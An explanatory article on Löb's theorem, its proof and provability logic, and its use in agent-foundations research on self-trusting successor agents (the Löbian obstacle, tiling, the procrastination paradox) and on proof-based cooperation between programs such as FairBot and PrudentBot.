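# Löb's theorem in agent foundations and the Löbian obstacle to self-trusting agents

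## What Löb's theorem says and why it holds

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Martin Löb published it in 1955. Roughly, a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable here, then it is true" only for statements that it already proves. For decades the theorem interested mainly logicians. It later became a tool in agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that studies idealised reasoners instead of existing software, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The agents in this research act only on what they can prove. The theorem makes it hard for such an agent to approve a successor that reasons as it does, a problem called the "Löbian obstacle". It also lets two such agents cooperate by each proving that the other will.

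### Proofs as numbers

A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and some rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by one of the rules, so a computer can check any supposed proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the natural numbers with addition and multiplication and include the principle of induction. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, written ⊥ (in PA, ⊥ can be 0 = 1). It is sound if everything it proves is true, which for PA means true of the natural numbers. Every sound system is consistent, but some consistent systems are not sound.

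PA's statements are about numbers, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how some of them can also be about proofs. He gave every statement and every proof a code number. Whether one number codes a proof of the statement coded by another can then be checked by calculation, and PA has a formula for this relation. □P stands for the arithmetical statement "there is a number that codes a PA proof of P". It is a sentence in PA's own language, which PA may or may not prove, whereas "PA proves P" is a claim about PA made from outside it.

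The soundness schema is the collection of all statements □P → P, one for every P. If PA is sound, every one of them is true. Löb's theorem settles which of them PA proves:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Löb's theorem looks wrong at first, and *Visibility Theory* (2026) quotes the philosopher George Boolos's explanation of why. To someone who does not separate truth from provability, □S → S seems trivially true for every S, including false ones. But "if S is false, S had better not be provable", so a premise that seems trivial should not be enough to prove S.

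### Henkin's question

Löb's theorem began as the answer to a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. Gödel had already constructed a sentence G that in effect expresses its own unprovability, in that PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, because PA can verify the proof, and it would prove ¬□G by the equivalence. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. The same argument doesn't settle Henkin's question, because a proof of his sentence H gives □H, which is equivalent to H and so produces no contradiction.

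Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer to Henkin's question depends on which formula expresses provability. *The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) presents Kreisel's examples in a simplified form that Henkin suggested. Take the predicate "x is provable and x is not t", where t names the sentence obtained by applying this predicate to t. That sentence contains the claim that t is not t, so PA refutes it. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove the sentence, so the predicate still picks out exactly the provable sentences. Its Henkin sentence is therefore refutable, while a similar construction with "or" gives a predicate whose Henkin sentence is provable. In a review, Henkin objected that such a formula expresses a different proposition that happens to have the same extension, and that the question about the ordinary provability formula was still open.

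In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb (1955) showed that Henkin's sentence is provable. He listed conditions that the ordinary provability formula meets and proved the result from those conditions alone. An earlier version of the four-page note treated only Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested the general theorem.

### The proof, line by line

Löb's paper has five conditions. Later writers trimmed them to three, the derivability conditions:

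- D1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- D2. PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3. PA proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because a proof of A is a particular number, and PA can carry out the calculation that checks it. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B, and PA can prove that this always works. D3 is D1 with the argument carried out inside PA. It is the most laborious of the three to prove, taking about a dozen pages of tedious detail according to the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

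The proof also needs a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P. PA has no expression for "this sentence", so Löb used a substitution trick that goes back to Gödel. The function sub(m, n) gives the code of the sentence formed by taking the formula with code m and replacing its variable with the number n. The formula "if the statement with code sub(x, x) is provable, then P" has some code k. Replacing x with k gives L, the sentence "if the statement with code sub(k, k) is provable, then P". The code of L is itself sub(k, k), so L is equivalent to □L → P.

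An old joke proof that Santa Claus exists has the same structure. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then Santa Claus exists if S is true, because that is what S states. Since we supposed that S is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows only that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

In the formal version "provable" replaces "true" and P replaces Santa Claus. PA proves each of the following lines, given that it proves line 8:

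1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. L → (□L → P), from 1.
3. □(L → (□L → P)), from 2 by D1.
4. □L → □(□L → P), from 3 by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □P), from 4 by D2.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □P, from 5 and 6.
8. □P → P, the hypothesis of the theorem.
9. □L → P, from 7 and 8.
10. L, from 1 and 9.
11. □L, from 10 by D1.
12. P, from 9 and 11.

The joke goes directly from "S is true" to "Santa Claus exists". The formal argument gets only from □L to □P, in line 7, and needs line 8 to get from □P to P. If PA is sound and P is false, line 8 is not available, so the argument stops at line 7 and nothing absurd follows. The joke has no need for a counterpart to line 8 because truth, unlike provability, is supposed to allow the step from "S is true" to S for every S. Its lesson is that arithmetic cannot contain a predicate for its own truth. L itself is harmless. When P is ⊥, L amounts to ¬□L,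 which is Gödel's sentence and is true but unprovable if PA is consistent.

Löb's theorem is a rule that leads from a proof of □P → P to a proof of P. It should not be read as the implication (□P → P) → P. If that implication were a theorem for every P, every unprovable statement would be true, including 2 = 1. When P has no proof, □P is false, so □P → P is true, and the implication then makes P true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set this as a puzzle for readers of *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, an August 2008 blog post. The error is in line 11. D1 applies to theorems, and L is not a theorem if it only follows from □P → P as a temporary assumption.

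### Gödel's second theorem and the logic GL

Henkin's question now takes one line. PA proves □H → H, since that is half of the equivalence defining H, so PA proves H.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent. If PA proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Adding the false axiom □⊥ to a consistent PA therefore gives a system that is consistent but unsound.

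Provability logic studies □ by itself, with letters in place of particular statements. Its standard system, GL (after Gödel and Löb), takes D2 as an axiom, permits the step from a theorem A to □A, and adds the axiom □(□P → P) → □P, which is Löb's theorem stated inside the system. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is complete for PA, meaning that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. A computer can decide whether GL proves a given formula, which is impossible for PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that the Löb axiom first appeared in 1963, in a paper on the logical basis of ethics that did not deal with arithmetic.

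### What the theorem means for self-trust

Whenever PA proves P, it also proves □P → P, because a conditional with a provable conclusion is provable. By Löb's theorem, these are the only cases in which PA proves □P → P. Someone who reasons strictly within PA can therefore accept each proof after inspecting it, but cannot say beforehand that whatever PA proves will be true. Assuming that an unseen proof of P exists does not let the reasoner conclude P without finding the proof.

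Adding the whole soundness schema for PA to PA gives a stronger system, which Yudkowsky calls PA+1. PA+1 proves that PA is sound, but it does not prove its own soundness. One can add a further schema for PA+1, and so on, but each system in the sequence proves the soundness only of the systems below it.

PA's inability to prove its own soundness is not evidence that it is unsound. If PA is sound, every instance of the schema is true, but PA cannot prove most of them. It cannot refute any of them either, because refuting □P → P would require proving that P is provable but false. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* remarks, a proof in PA that PA can be trusted would not have reassured anyone, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

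Philosophers of mathematics have looked for a notion of trust that fits these facts. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) treats accepting a theory as committing one to its reflection principles, which are general versions of the soundness schema, even though the theory does not prove them. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) describes a weaker test, which requires a trustworthy theory to be consistent with the statement of its own soundness. PA passes if it is sound, because PA+1 is then sound too. Löb's theorem does not rule out this weaker kind of trust, which seems close to what people ordinarily mean when they say they trust arithmetic.

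The theorem applies beyond arithmetic, because the proof uses only the three conditions on □ and the existence of L. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that it holds for □ read as "the agent knows" whenever the same conditions hold. These conditions are easy to meet. Visser (2026) observes in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* that even "x = x", which has nothing to do with proof, satisfies them.

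Löb's theorem has a stranger consequence when □A is read as "A follows in PA from my mathematical beliefs". The textbook shows that D1 to D3 hold on this reading if a mechanical procedure could list those beliefs and they are consistent with PA. By Löb's theorem, if my beliefs imply that 1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from them, then 1 + 1 = 3 does follow from them. Yet most people would say they believe that 1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from their own beliefs about arithmetic. The result applies to an idealised believer whose beliefs include all their consequences and who can describe all of those beliefs in a formula, and it is doubtful that any person fits that description.

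### Yudkowsky's use of the theorem

The *Cartoon Guide* made the theorem familiar to many who later worked on agent foundations. Its drawings present PA as a friend we trust because it has not yet been wrong. Yudkowsky then shows how the theorem would turn a PA proof of "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is correct" into a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. The accompanying post sums up the result by saying that a system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent", which is right if "assert" means "prove for every statement". It also mentions in a parenthesis that this may be a problem for self-modifying AIs.

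Two days later, Yudkowsky drew a general lesson about reasoning by comparing PA, PA+1 and an imagined system called Self-PA to pocket calculators. Self-PA has PA's axioms plus the soundness schema for Self-PA itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves everything. PA is like an ordinary calculator that computes 2 + 3. PA+1 is like a calculator that computes what the ordinary one would display, and it also gets 5. Self-PA is like a calculator that computes what it will itself display when someone presses 2 + 3, so any answer, even 54, is correct. Yudkowsky concluded that a belief should rest on a specific argument within some framework, never on the fact that one believes it.

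Yudkowsky applied this to morality. He compared being moved by particular moral arguments to accepting particular proofs, which is different from having general permission to do whatever one prefers. The next day's post, *No License To Be Human*, explained that he has a human moral outlook but does not think that being human makes an action right, or that a reasoner's coherence on reflection makes its conclusions correct.

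The mathematics fully supports the distinction between the three systems but gives less support to the rest. The self-consulting calculator goes wrong because nothing determines its answer, whereas Self-PA goes wrong because it proves every answer. Henkin's sentence, the nearest thing in arithmetic to a claim that rests on itself, is provable. A person who thinks "my moral judgements are mostly right" does not hold the soundness schema, which allows no exceptions, and moral judgement has no obvious counterpart to D1, D2 and D3. Yudkowsky allowed for some of this. He granted that people, unlike formal systems, cannot avoid asking why they should trust their own framework, suspected that using induction to defend induction may be legitimate, and left open whether Löb's theorem applies directly. PA with the axiom □⊥ added is a better parallel than the calculators for his point about coherence,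 because it is consistent but still wrong.

Some readers said the moral theory was relativism under another name. Others accepted the distinction between levels but objected that, on Yudkowsky's account, a person's own values determine what "right" refers to. Löb's theorem cannot resolve that dispute, because both sides can accept the proof.

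## An agent that must prove its successor safe

In 2013 Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff turned that parenthetical remark about self-modifying AIs into a formal problem. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* concerns an agent, the parent, that acts only on proofs and is deciding whether to build another agent, the successor. The successor may be a separate machine or the parent's own next version. A design tiles if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, generation after generation, as identical tiles cover a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later research proposal, applies the word to properties such as safety. A property tiles if agents that have it will not remove it when they rewrite themselves or each other.

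Yudkowsky explained the focus on proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the June 2013 announcement of the paper. A self-improving AI may rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite had an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the risk over a hundred rewrites would be about 63%. Testing each new version on sample problems cannot make the risk per rewrite low enough. A proof adds no such risk at each step if its axioms are true, and computer chips are predictable enough for proofs about their behavior. Yudkowsky offered the model as a starting point, not as a description of a realistic AI.

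### The step that needs soundness

Let G be the statement that the parent's goal is met. The parent takes an action only if it has proved that the action leads to G or leaves things undisturbed. Leaving the second option aside, it needs a proof of b → G, where b stands for "the agent takes action b". The successor follows the same rule. When the parent considers building the successor, it would like to argue as follows:

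1. The successor takes an action b only if it has proved b → G. The parent can confirm this by reading the successor's code.
2. So whichever action b the successor takes, □(b → G) is true.
3. So b → G is true.
4. The successor takes b, so G is true.

Line 3 goes from "the successor proved its action good" to "the action is good". The parent does not know which action the successor will choose, so it needs the instance □(b → G) → (b → G) of the soundness schema for every action open to the successor. If parent and successor use the same system, Löb's theorem allows the parent to prove an instance only if it can already prove b → G. The Löbian obstacle is that the parent would have to prove in advance that every available action leads to the goal, including the actions that the successor's rule is meant to exclude.

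*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes the same point about delegation. Accepting another agent's judgement on one particular action requires much less than giving that agent general permission to act, because general permission requires affirming every judgement it might make. The paper then proposes avoiding the problem by reasoning about what an agent may assert instead of what it can prove.

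The obstacle also arises for agents that compare expected utilities instead of pursuing a goal that is either met or missed. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied an agent with a safe default, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests improvements. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. To approve a successor that uses the same proof system, the agent would have to prove that no possible action is worse than the successor's default. Because the model treats leaving the code alone as a rewrite into an identical agent, the obstacle also affects an agent that only plans to keep running.

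Fallenstein and Soares found the same problem in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. A Gödel machine has to prove that rewriting is better than not rewriting, and not rewriting means continuing to use its present proof checker. Because it cannot prove its own system consistent, it cannot rule out that this checker would accept any policy at all, including, by luck, the best one. It therefore cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

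A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. In the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2, PA+3, each system proves the soundness of the one before, so a parent that uses PA+3 can carry out line 3 for a successor that uses PA+2. That successor can build one that uses PA+1, which can build one that uses PA, but the sequence has no weaker system for the next successor. Starting with a higher system makes the chain longer but still finite. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with seven layers of trust above ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can justify exactly seven rewrites. Each new version also proves fewer theorems than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to be improvements.

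### The Vingean principle

The parent could avoid the obstacle by simulating the successor. If it found that the successor would take action b in a given situation, it could look for its own proof of b → G. It would then be accepting a particular proof it had inspected, which Löb's theorem permits.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the problem with this using Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, since anyone who could would play chess as well as Deep Blue. They gave up knowing its particular moves and relied instead on an abstract understanding of why those moves would tend to win. The Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, requires that a parent be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. A parent that simulated its successor in every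 situation would have to do all of the successor's thinking beforehand, and would then have no reason to build it.

### Chains that never run out

An agent using PA+3 eventually runs out of successors because its chain of systems has a last member. Suppose instead that there is an endless sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which each Tₙ consists of PA and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent using T₀ could build one using T₁, which could build one using T₂, and so on forever.

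All of these systems are inconsistent. Let D be the statement "at least one system in the sequence is consistent", and let PA + D be PA with D as an extra axiom. Every Tₙ proves D, because it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA + D proves that some Tₙ is consistent and that this Tₙ includes PA and proves D, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA + D is therefore inconsistent. Every Tₙ proves everything that PA + D proves, so every Tₙ is inconsistent too.

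Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair the sequence by giving Tₙ the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ only on the condition that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). If ZF is consistent, no number encodes such a proof. Tₙ can then prove the condition for its particular n by calculation, so the agent can trust its successor. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent. This blocks the argument about D, and the systems are consistent if ZF is.

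The theories Tₙ are not sound, however, because each of them proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let S be the statement that every Tₙ proves "ZF is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, we can prove S in PA by deriving it there from the assumption that PA proves S. Take any n. If n encodes a contradiction in ZF, this can be verified in Tₙ, so Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. If not, Tₙ has the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. By the assumption, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent, so by soundness Tₙ also proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent in this chain can trust its successors forever, but it also expects someone to find a contradiction in ZF, and would accept a plan that achieves its goal only when that happens.

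### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky's 2013 note *The Procrastination Paradox* showed that a false belief about set theory can make an agent fail at a goal unrelated to set theory. Fallenstein and Soares give a simple version of the example. An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it now. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

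The reasoning applies to any endless chain in which each system proves the full soundness schema for the next. Let the agent at step n use Tₙ and press the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will. From the next agent's code, Tₙ proves that the next agent either presses the button or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will. Since Tₙ also proves Tₙ₊₁ sound, it proves that the button gets pressed after step n. The agent at step n therefore doesn't press the button. The same holds at every step, so the button is never pressed and every Tₙ has proved something false. No endless chain of this kind can consist of sound systems, whatever conditions keep it consistent.

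This defeats the repaired chain. It also shows what goes wrong in practice when an agent assumes that its own system is sound, and the demonstration doesn't rely on the fact that such a system proves everything. Fallenstein and Soares note that nearly the same paradox arose in a scheme that used probabilities in place of proofs. The finite chain from PA+3 to PA avoids the paradox because its last agent has no successor to rely on. An agent that uses plain ZFC also avoids it, because the Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from proving that its successor will make sure the button is pressed, so it presses the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

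The mistake lies in the whole chain of trust rather than in any single act of trust. Each agent would be right to rely on the next if the next had independent grounds for believing that the button will be pressed. But each agent's grounds are always the next agent's belief, and no agent ever presses the button. If there were a deadline, the last agent before it would have to press the button, and the earlier agents could reason back from there.

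### A sound chain for limited goals

An infinite chain of sound systems is possible if each system proves less about the next. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes such a chain, which Fallenstein found with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop. It keeps the condition on n, with ZFC in place of ZF, but the claim in Tₙ is only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, not that it is sound.

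Consistency is enough for goals such as "do not destroy the world". Such a goal states that something holds at every time, and a computer could check each time separately if the world is computable. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ falsely proved that an action would never destroy the world. Then the world would be destroyed at some time, and even PA could verify this by calculation. Tₙ₊₁ would therefore prove it too, and would be inconsistent. So an agent that knows Tₙ₊₁ is consistent can believe any proof in Tₙ₊₁ that an action meets such a goal.

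"Someone will press the button eventually" has a different form. If it is false, no single moment shows that, so a consistent system could still prove it. "ZF is inconsistent" has the same form, which is why Fallenstein's chain need not inherit the earlier chain's false theorem. The systems also don't keep getting weaker in every sense, because from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength.

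The restriction is severe, because many goals require something to happen eventually. Fallenstein and Soares showed how to recover some of these goals by giving later times less weight, so that the weights add up to a finite total. If an action is supposed to achieve a certain score but nothing good ever happens, the remaining weight eventually becomes too small to reach that score. A false promise therefore fails at a definite time, just as a broken promise not to destroy the world does. An agent with such a goal cares about when someone presses the button, not only whether someone does.

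### Trust that counts down

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, presented in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, lets parent and successor use exactly the same system. It adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. Under the new axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and this system proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1, so the agent can conclude slightly less than what was proved.

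To use this, the agent replaces "safe forever" with "safe for κ steps". It knows that its successor will act only on a proof that the action is safe for κ steps. By the new axioms, the successor's action is then safe for κ − 1 steps. The agent's own step comes first, so building the successor is safe for κ steps, as the agent had to prove. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, and no agent in the series has to use a weaker system.

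The system is sound for every number κ can stand for, by induction. The new axioms apply only when κ is greater than 0, so they are vacuously true when κ is 0, and all theorems are therefore true in that case. When κ is 1, the axioms mean only that theorems are true when κ is 0, which has just been established. In general, the axioms are true at each later value because the theorems are true at the value before.

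Löb's theorem doesn't apply because, given a proof that a statement holds for κ, the axioms let the system conclude only that it holds for κ − 1. A contradiction doesn't mention κ, so replacing κ with κ − 1 leaves it unchanged, and the axioms therefore imply that the system is consistent if κ is greater than 0. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system then cannot prove that κ is greater than 0.

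The agent cannot rule out that its trust in successors has already run out. It aims for safety for κ steps, but κ does not measure anything in the world, and nobody has a reason to care about safety for exactly that long. The agent behaves well because it does not know the value of κ. It cannot prove that a plan leading to disaster at step 1,000 is safe for κ steps, since κ might be 1,001. An outsider can see that a proof about an unspecified κ holds for every number, so the agent's actions are safe for any number of steps. The agent cannot draw this conclusion, even though it is the reason people would trust the agent.

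### Model polymorphism in a proof assistant

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a related construction in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. Kumar and others had already described this logic inside itself and shown that whatever the inner copy proves is true in every model of it. Fallenstein and Kumar built a model in which statements mean the same thing in the inner logic as in the outer one, so they could infer P from "the inner logic proves P".

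The outer logic must assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which the inner logic does not assume. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that the usual operations of set theory cannot reach it from smaller sizes. To trust a copy that assumes one such cardinal, the outer logic has to assume two, and so on.

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. If updates cannot alter the replacement mechanism, a single proof that the mechanism is reliable is enough. The problem is harder when an update changes the mechanism too. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, with any later versions it allows, behaves safely for t updates, and let L(t) mean roughly that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. The system installs v only if it has a proof that L(t) → Safe(t, v) for every t.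 In the outer logic, the existence of this proof implies L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v), which requires one more cardinal. But installing v uses one update, so the current system is safe for t + 1 updates if L(t + 1) holds. This has the same form as the original requirement, and v can apply the same argument to its own updates.

The number of cardinals decreases much as κ does, but t is an ordinary variable, and the proof covers all its values. The agent no longer has to care about a mysterious κ. Instead, anyone who wants to conclude that the system is safe for every number of updates must accept L(t) for every t. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinity, is enough to provide a model in which L(t) holds for every t. Set theorists often assume that such a cardinal exists, but ZFC cannot prove it, and it is a very strong assumption to make for a single file.

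MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that researchers had done little hands-on work of this kind, and that theory alone might mislead them about where the engineering difficulties are. The most important unexpected difficulty came from the way HOL lets one definition apply to many types of object. The project took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof scripts. It automated the reasoning for the operating system but did not include a self-modifying system, which Fallenstein and Kumar left for later work.

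### Asking only for a future proof

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025) avoids κ and large cardinals by weakening what the parent has to prove. A program can be asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. Accepting the chocolate is the desired behavior, so the obvious definition calls a program good if it and every program in any finite chain of successors starting from it accept the chocolate. The obvious program takes the chocolate and accepts any successor that it can prove good. To accept itself, it would have to prove that every provably good program is good. This includes proving that no program that refuses chocolate is provably good, which amounts to proving its own system consistent.

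Payor changed the definition so that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in this same sense. The revised program takes the chocolate and accepts exactly the provably good successors. It is good if every provably good successor is provably good, which is trivially true. The program can therefore prove itself good and accept itself. It also accepts the original program and every successor that the original accepted.

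By Löb's theorem, all solutions to this circular definition are provably equivalent. One reader noticed this and withdrew an earlier objection that the program might trust exact copies of itself but not variants that used a different solution.

The program's proof about itself shows only that each successor will come with a proof, not that the successors will take the chocolate. To conclude that they will, an outsider has to trust the system and follow the chain one program at a time. Payor calls the method brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that accepts other programs on a proof that a proof of their goodness exists, because it still cannot conclude from the first proof that the second exists. Payor also notes that someone had proposed the idea thirteen years earlier.

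The method also depends on the chocolate being due at every step. If the same revision were applied to the button, a program would count as good if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that is provably good in this sense. A program that never presses the button and always hands over to itself would then be good exactly when it is provably good. The statement that it is good would be a Henkin sentence, which is provable by Löb's theorem, so a parent using this test would approve the program even though it never presses the button.

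## Programs that prove things about their own choices

Although a parent cannot prove □P → P for every action its successor might take, a programmer can make it provable for one particular P by writing a program that makes P true whenever it finds a proof of P. PA then proves □P → P from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P, and the program finds that proof and makes P true. This lets programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can also make a program take $5 when it could have had $10.

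### Cooperation between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own).

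The outcome can change if the players submit programs that read each other's source code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses a program to submit. In 1988, J. V. Howard described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It is a program equilibrium for both players to submit this program, because each gets 2 and would get at most 1 by switching to any other program.

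Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and note that its cooperation is fragile, because two versions that differ only in a comment or in the programming language defect against each other. Simulating the opponent doesn't easily solve this, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Suppose two FairBots meet, possibly written in different languages. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. PA proves each of these lines:

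1. □B → A and □A → B, from the two programs' code.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, from 3 by Löb's theorem.

So both programs find the proofs they are looking for and cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. Each FairBot would defect if it found no proof, but they don't both defect, because Löb's theorem implies that they take the action that requires a proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines the reverse program, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. By the same argument, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot.

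If PA is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate with it. A player who replaces FairBot with a program that defects against the other FairBot therefore gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2 at no risk. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot. Their example is a cold virus that could mutate and make its host much sicker, but won't. People with colds don't feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

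Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets the second condition because it would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved the falsehood that DefectBot cooperates. Ruling out such a proof requires assuming that PA is consistent, which is why this condition uses the stronger system. Once the second condition is met, PrudentBot and FairBot each cooperate if PA proves that the other does, and Löb's theorem applies as before. The same argument applies to two PrudentBots.

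PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts toward a third program. Suppose a program checks only what PA proves about how its opponent acts toward it. If this program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does. Its check gives the same result for both opponents, so it cooperates with both.

No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They also say their results don't show that rational agents will cooperate in practice, because the programs have to exchange their code with perfect reliability and the computations may be impossibly long.

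### Proofs of limited length

No real computer can run FairBot, because it searches through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version that searches only proofs of up to k characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do if k were very large. Most expected each program to wait for the other until both reached the limit and defected, and nobody gave a valid argument for cooperation.

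Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be the statement that two copies with limit k cooperate. The proof system can show from their code that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The theorem requires a system that can represent every computable function and write the number k in about log k symbols. Critch also lets proofs use abbreviations. There must also be a function E that limits the length of checking proofs inside the system: if a statement has a proof of n characters, the system must be able to prove in at most E(n) characters that such a proof exists. The theorem applies to FairBot if E(log k), up to constant factors, grows more slowly than k. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, which is more than enough.

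A single general argument of fixed length covers every k, so the programs do not have to work through an endless series of proofs about each other's proofs. Applying this argument to a particular k mostly means writing down that number, and a million takes only about 20 binary digits. The proof the programs need therefore grows roughly with log k, while the limit grows with k, so the proof fits once k is large enough. If k is too small, neither program finds the proof and both defect.

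*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a concrete proof system and formalizes the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It proves a polynomial bound of degree 16 on E instead of assuming a bound. This is much weaker than Critch's estimate but still sufficient, because the argument applies E only to lengths far below k.

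They also settled what happens when FairBot with a length limit, which they call DupocBot (defect unless proof of cooperation), plays CupodBot with the same limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell had listed this as an open problem. In the new proof system DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit.

DupocBot and CupodBot are the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. The axioms treat these actions symmetrically, so swapping their names turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. Either both programs find the proof they want or neither does, and in both cases they take opposite actions. If DupocBot cooperated, it would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The main difficulty was that sentences normally refer to programs by code numbers, which stay the same when the action names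 are swapped. Duclaux and colleagues constructed program names that change in the right way.

CupodBot therefore gets 0, even though DupocBot defects. DupocBot defects only because its search fails, and proving that a search up to length k fails may take more than k characters. PrudentBot has a similar problem when both its tests use the same limit k. Whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with itself, depends on how long a proof the system needs to show that it has no short contradiction, which is an open question. Barasz and colleagues had expected their theorems to hold for length-limited programs "with the right parameters", and a much larger limit for the DefectBot test might be enough.

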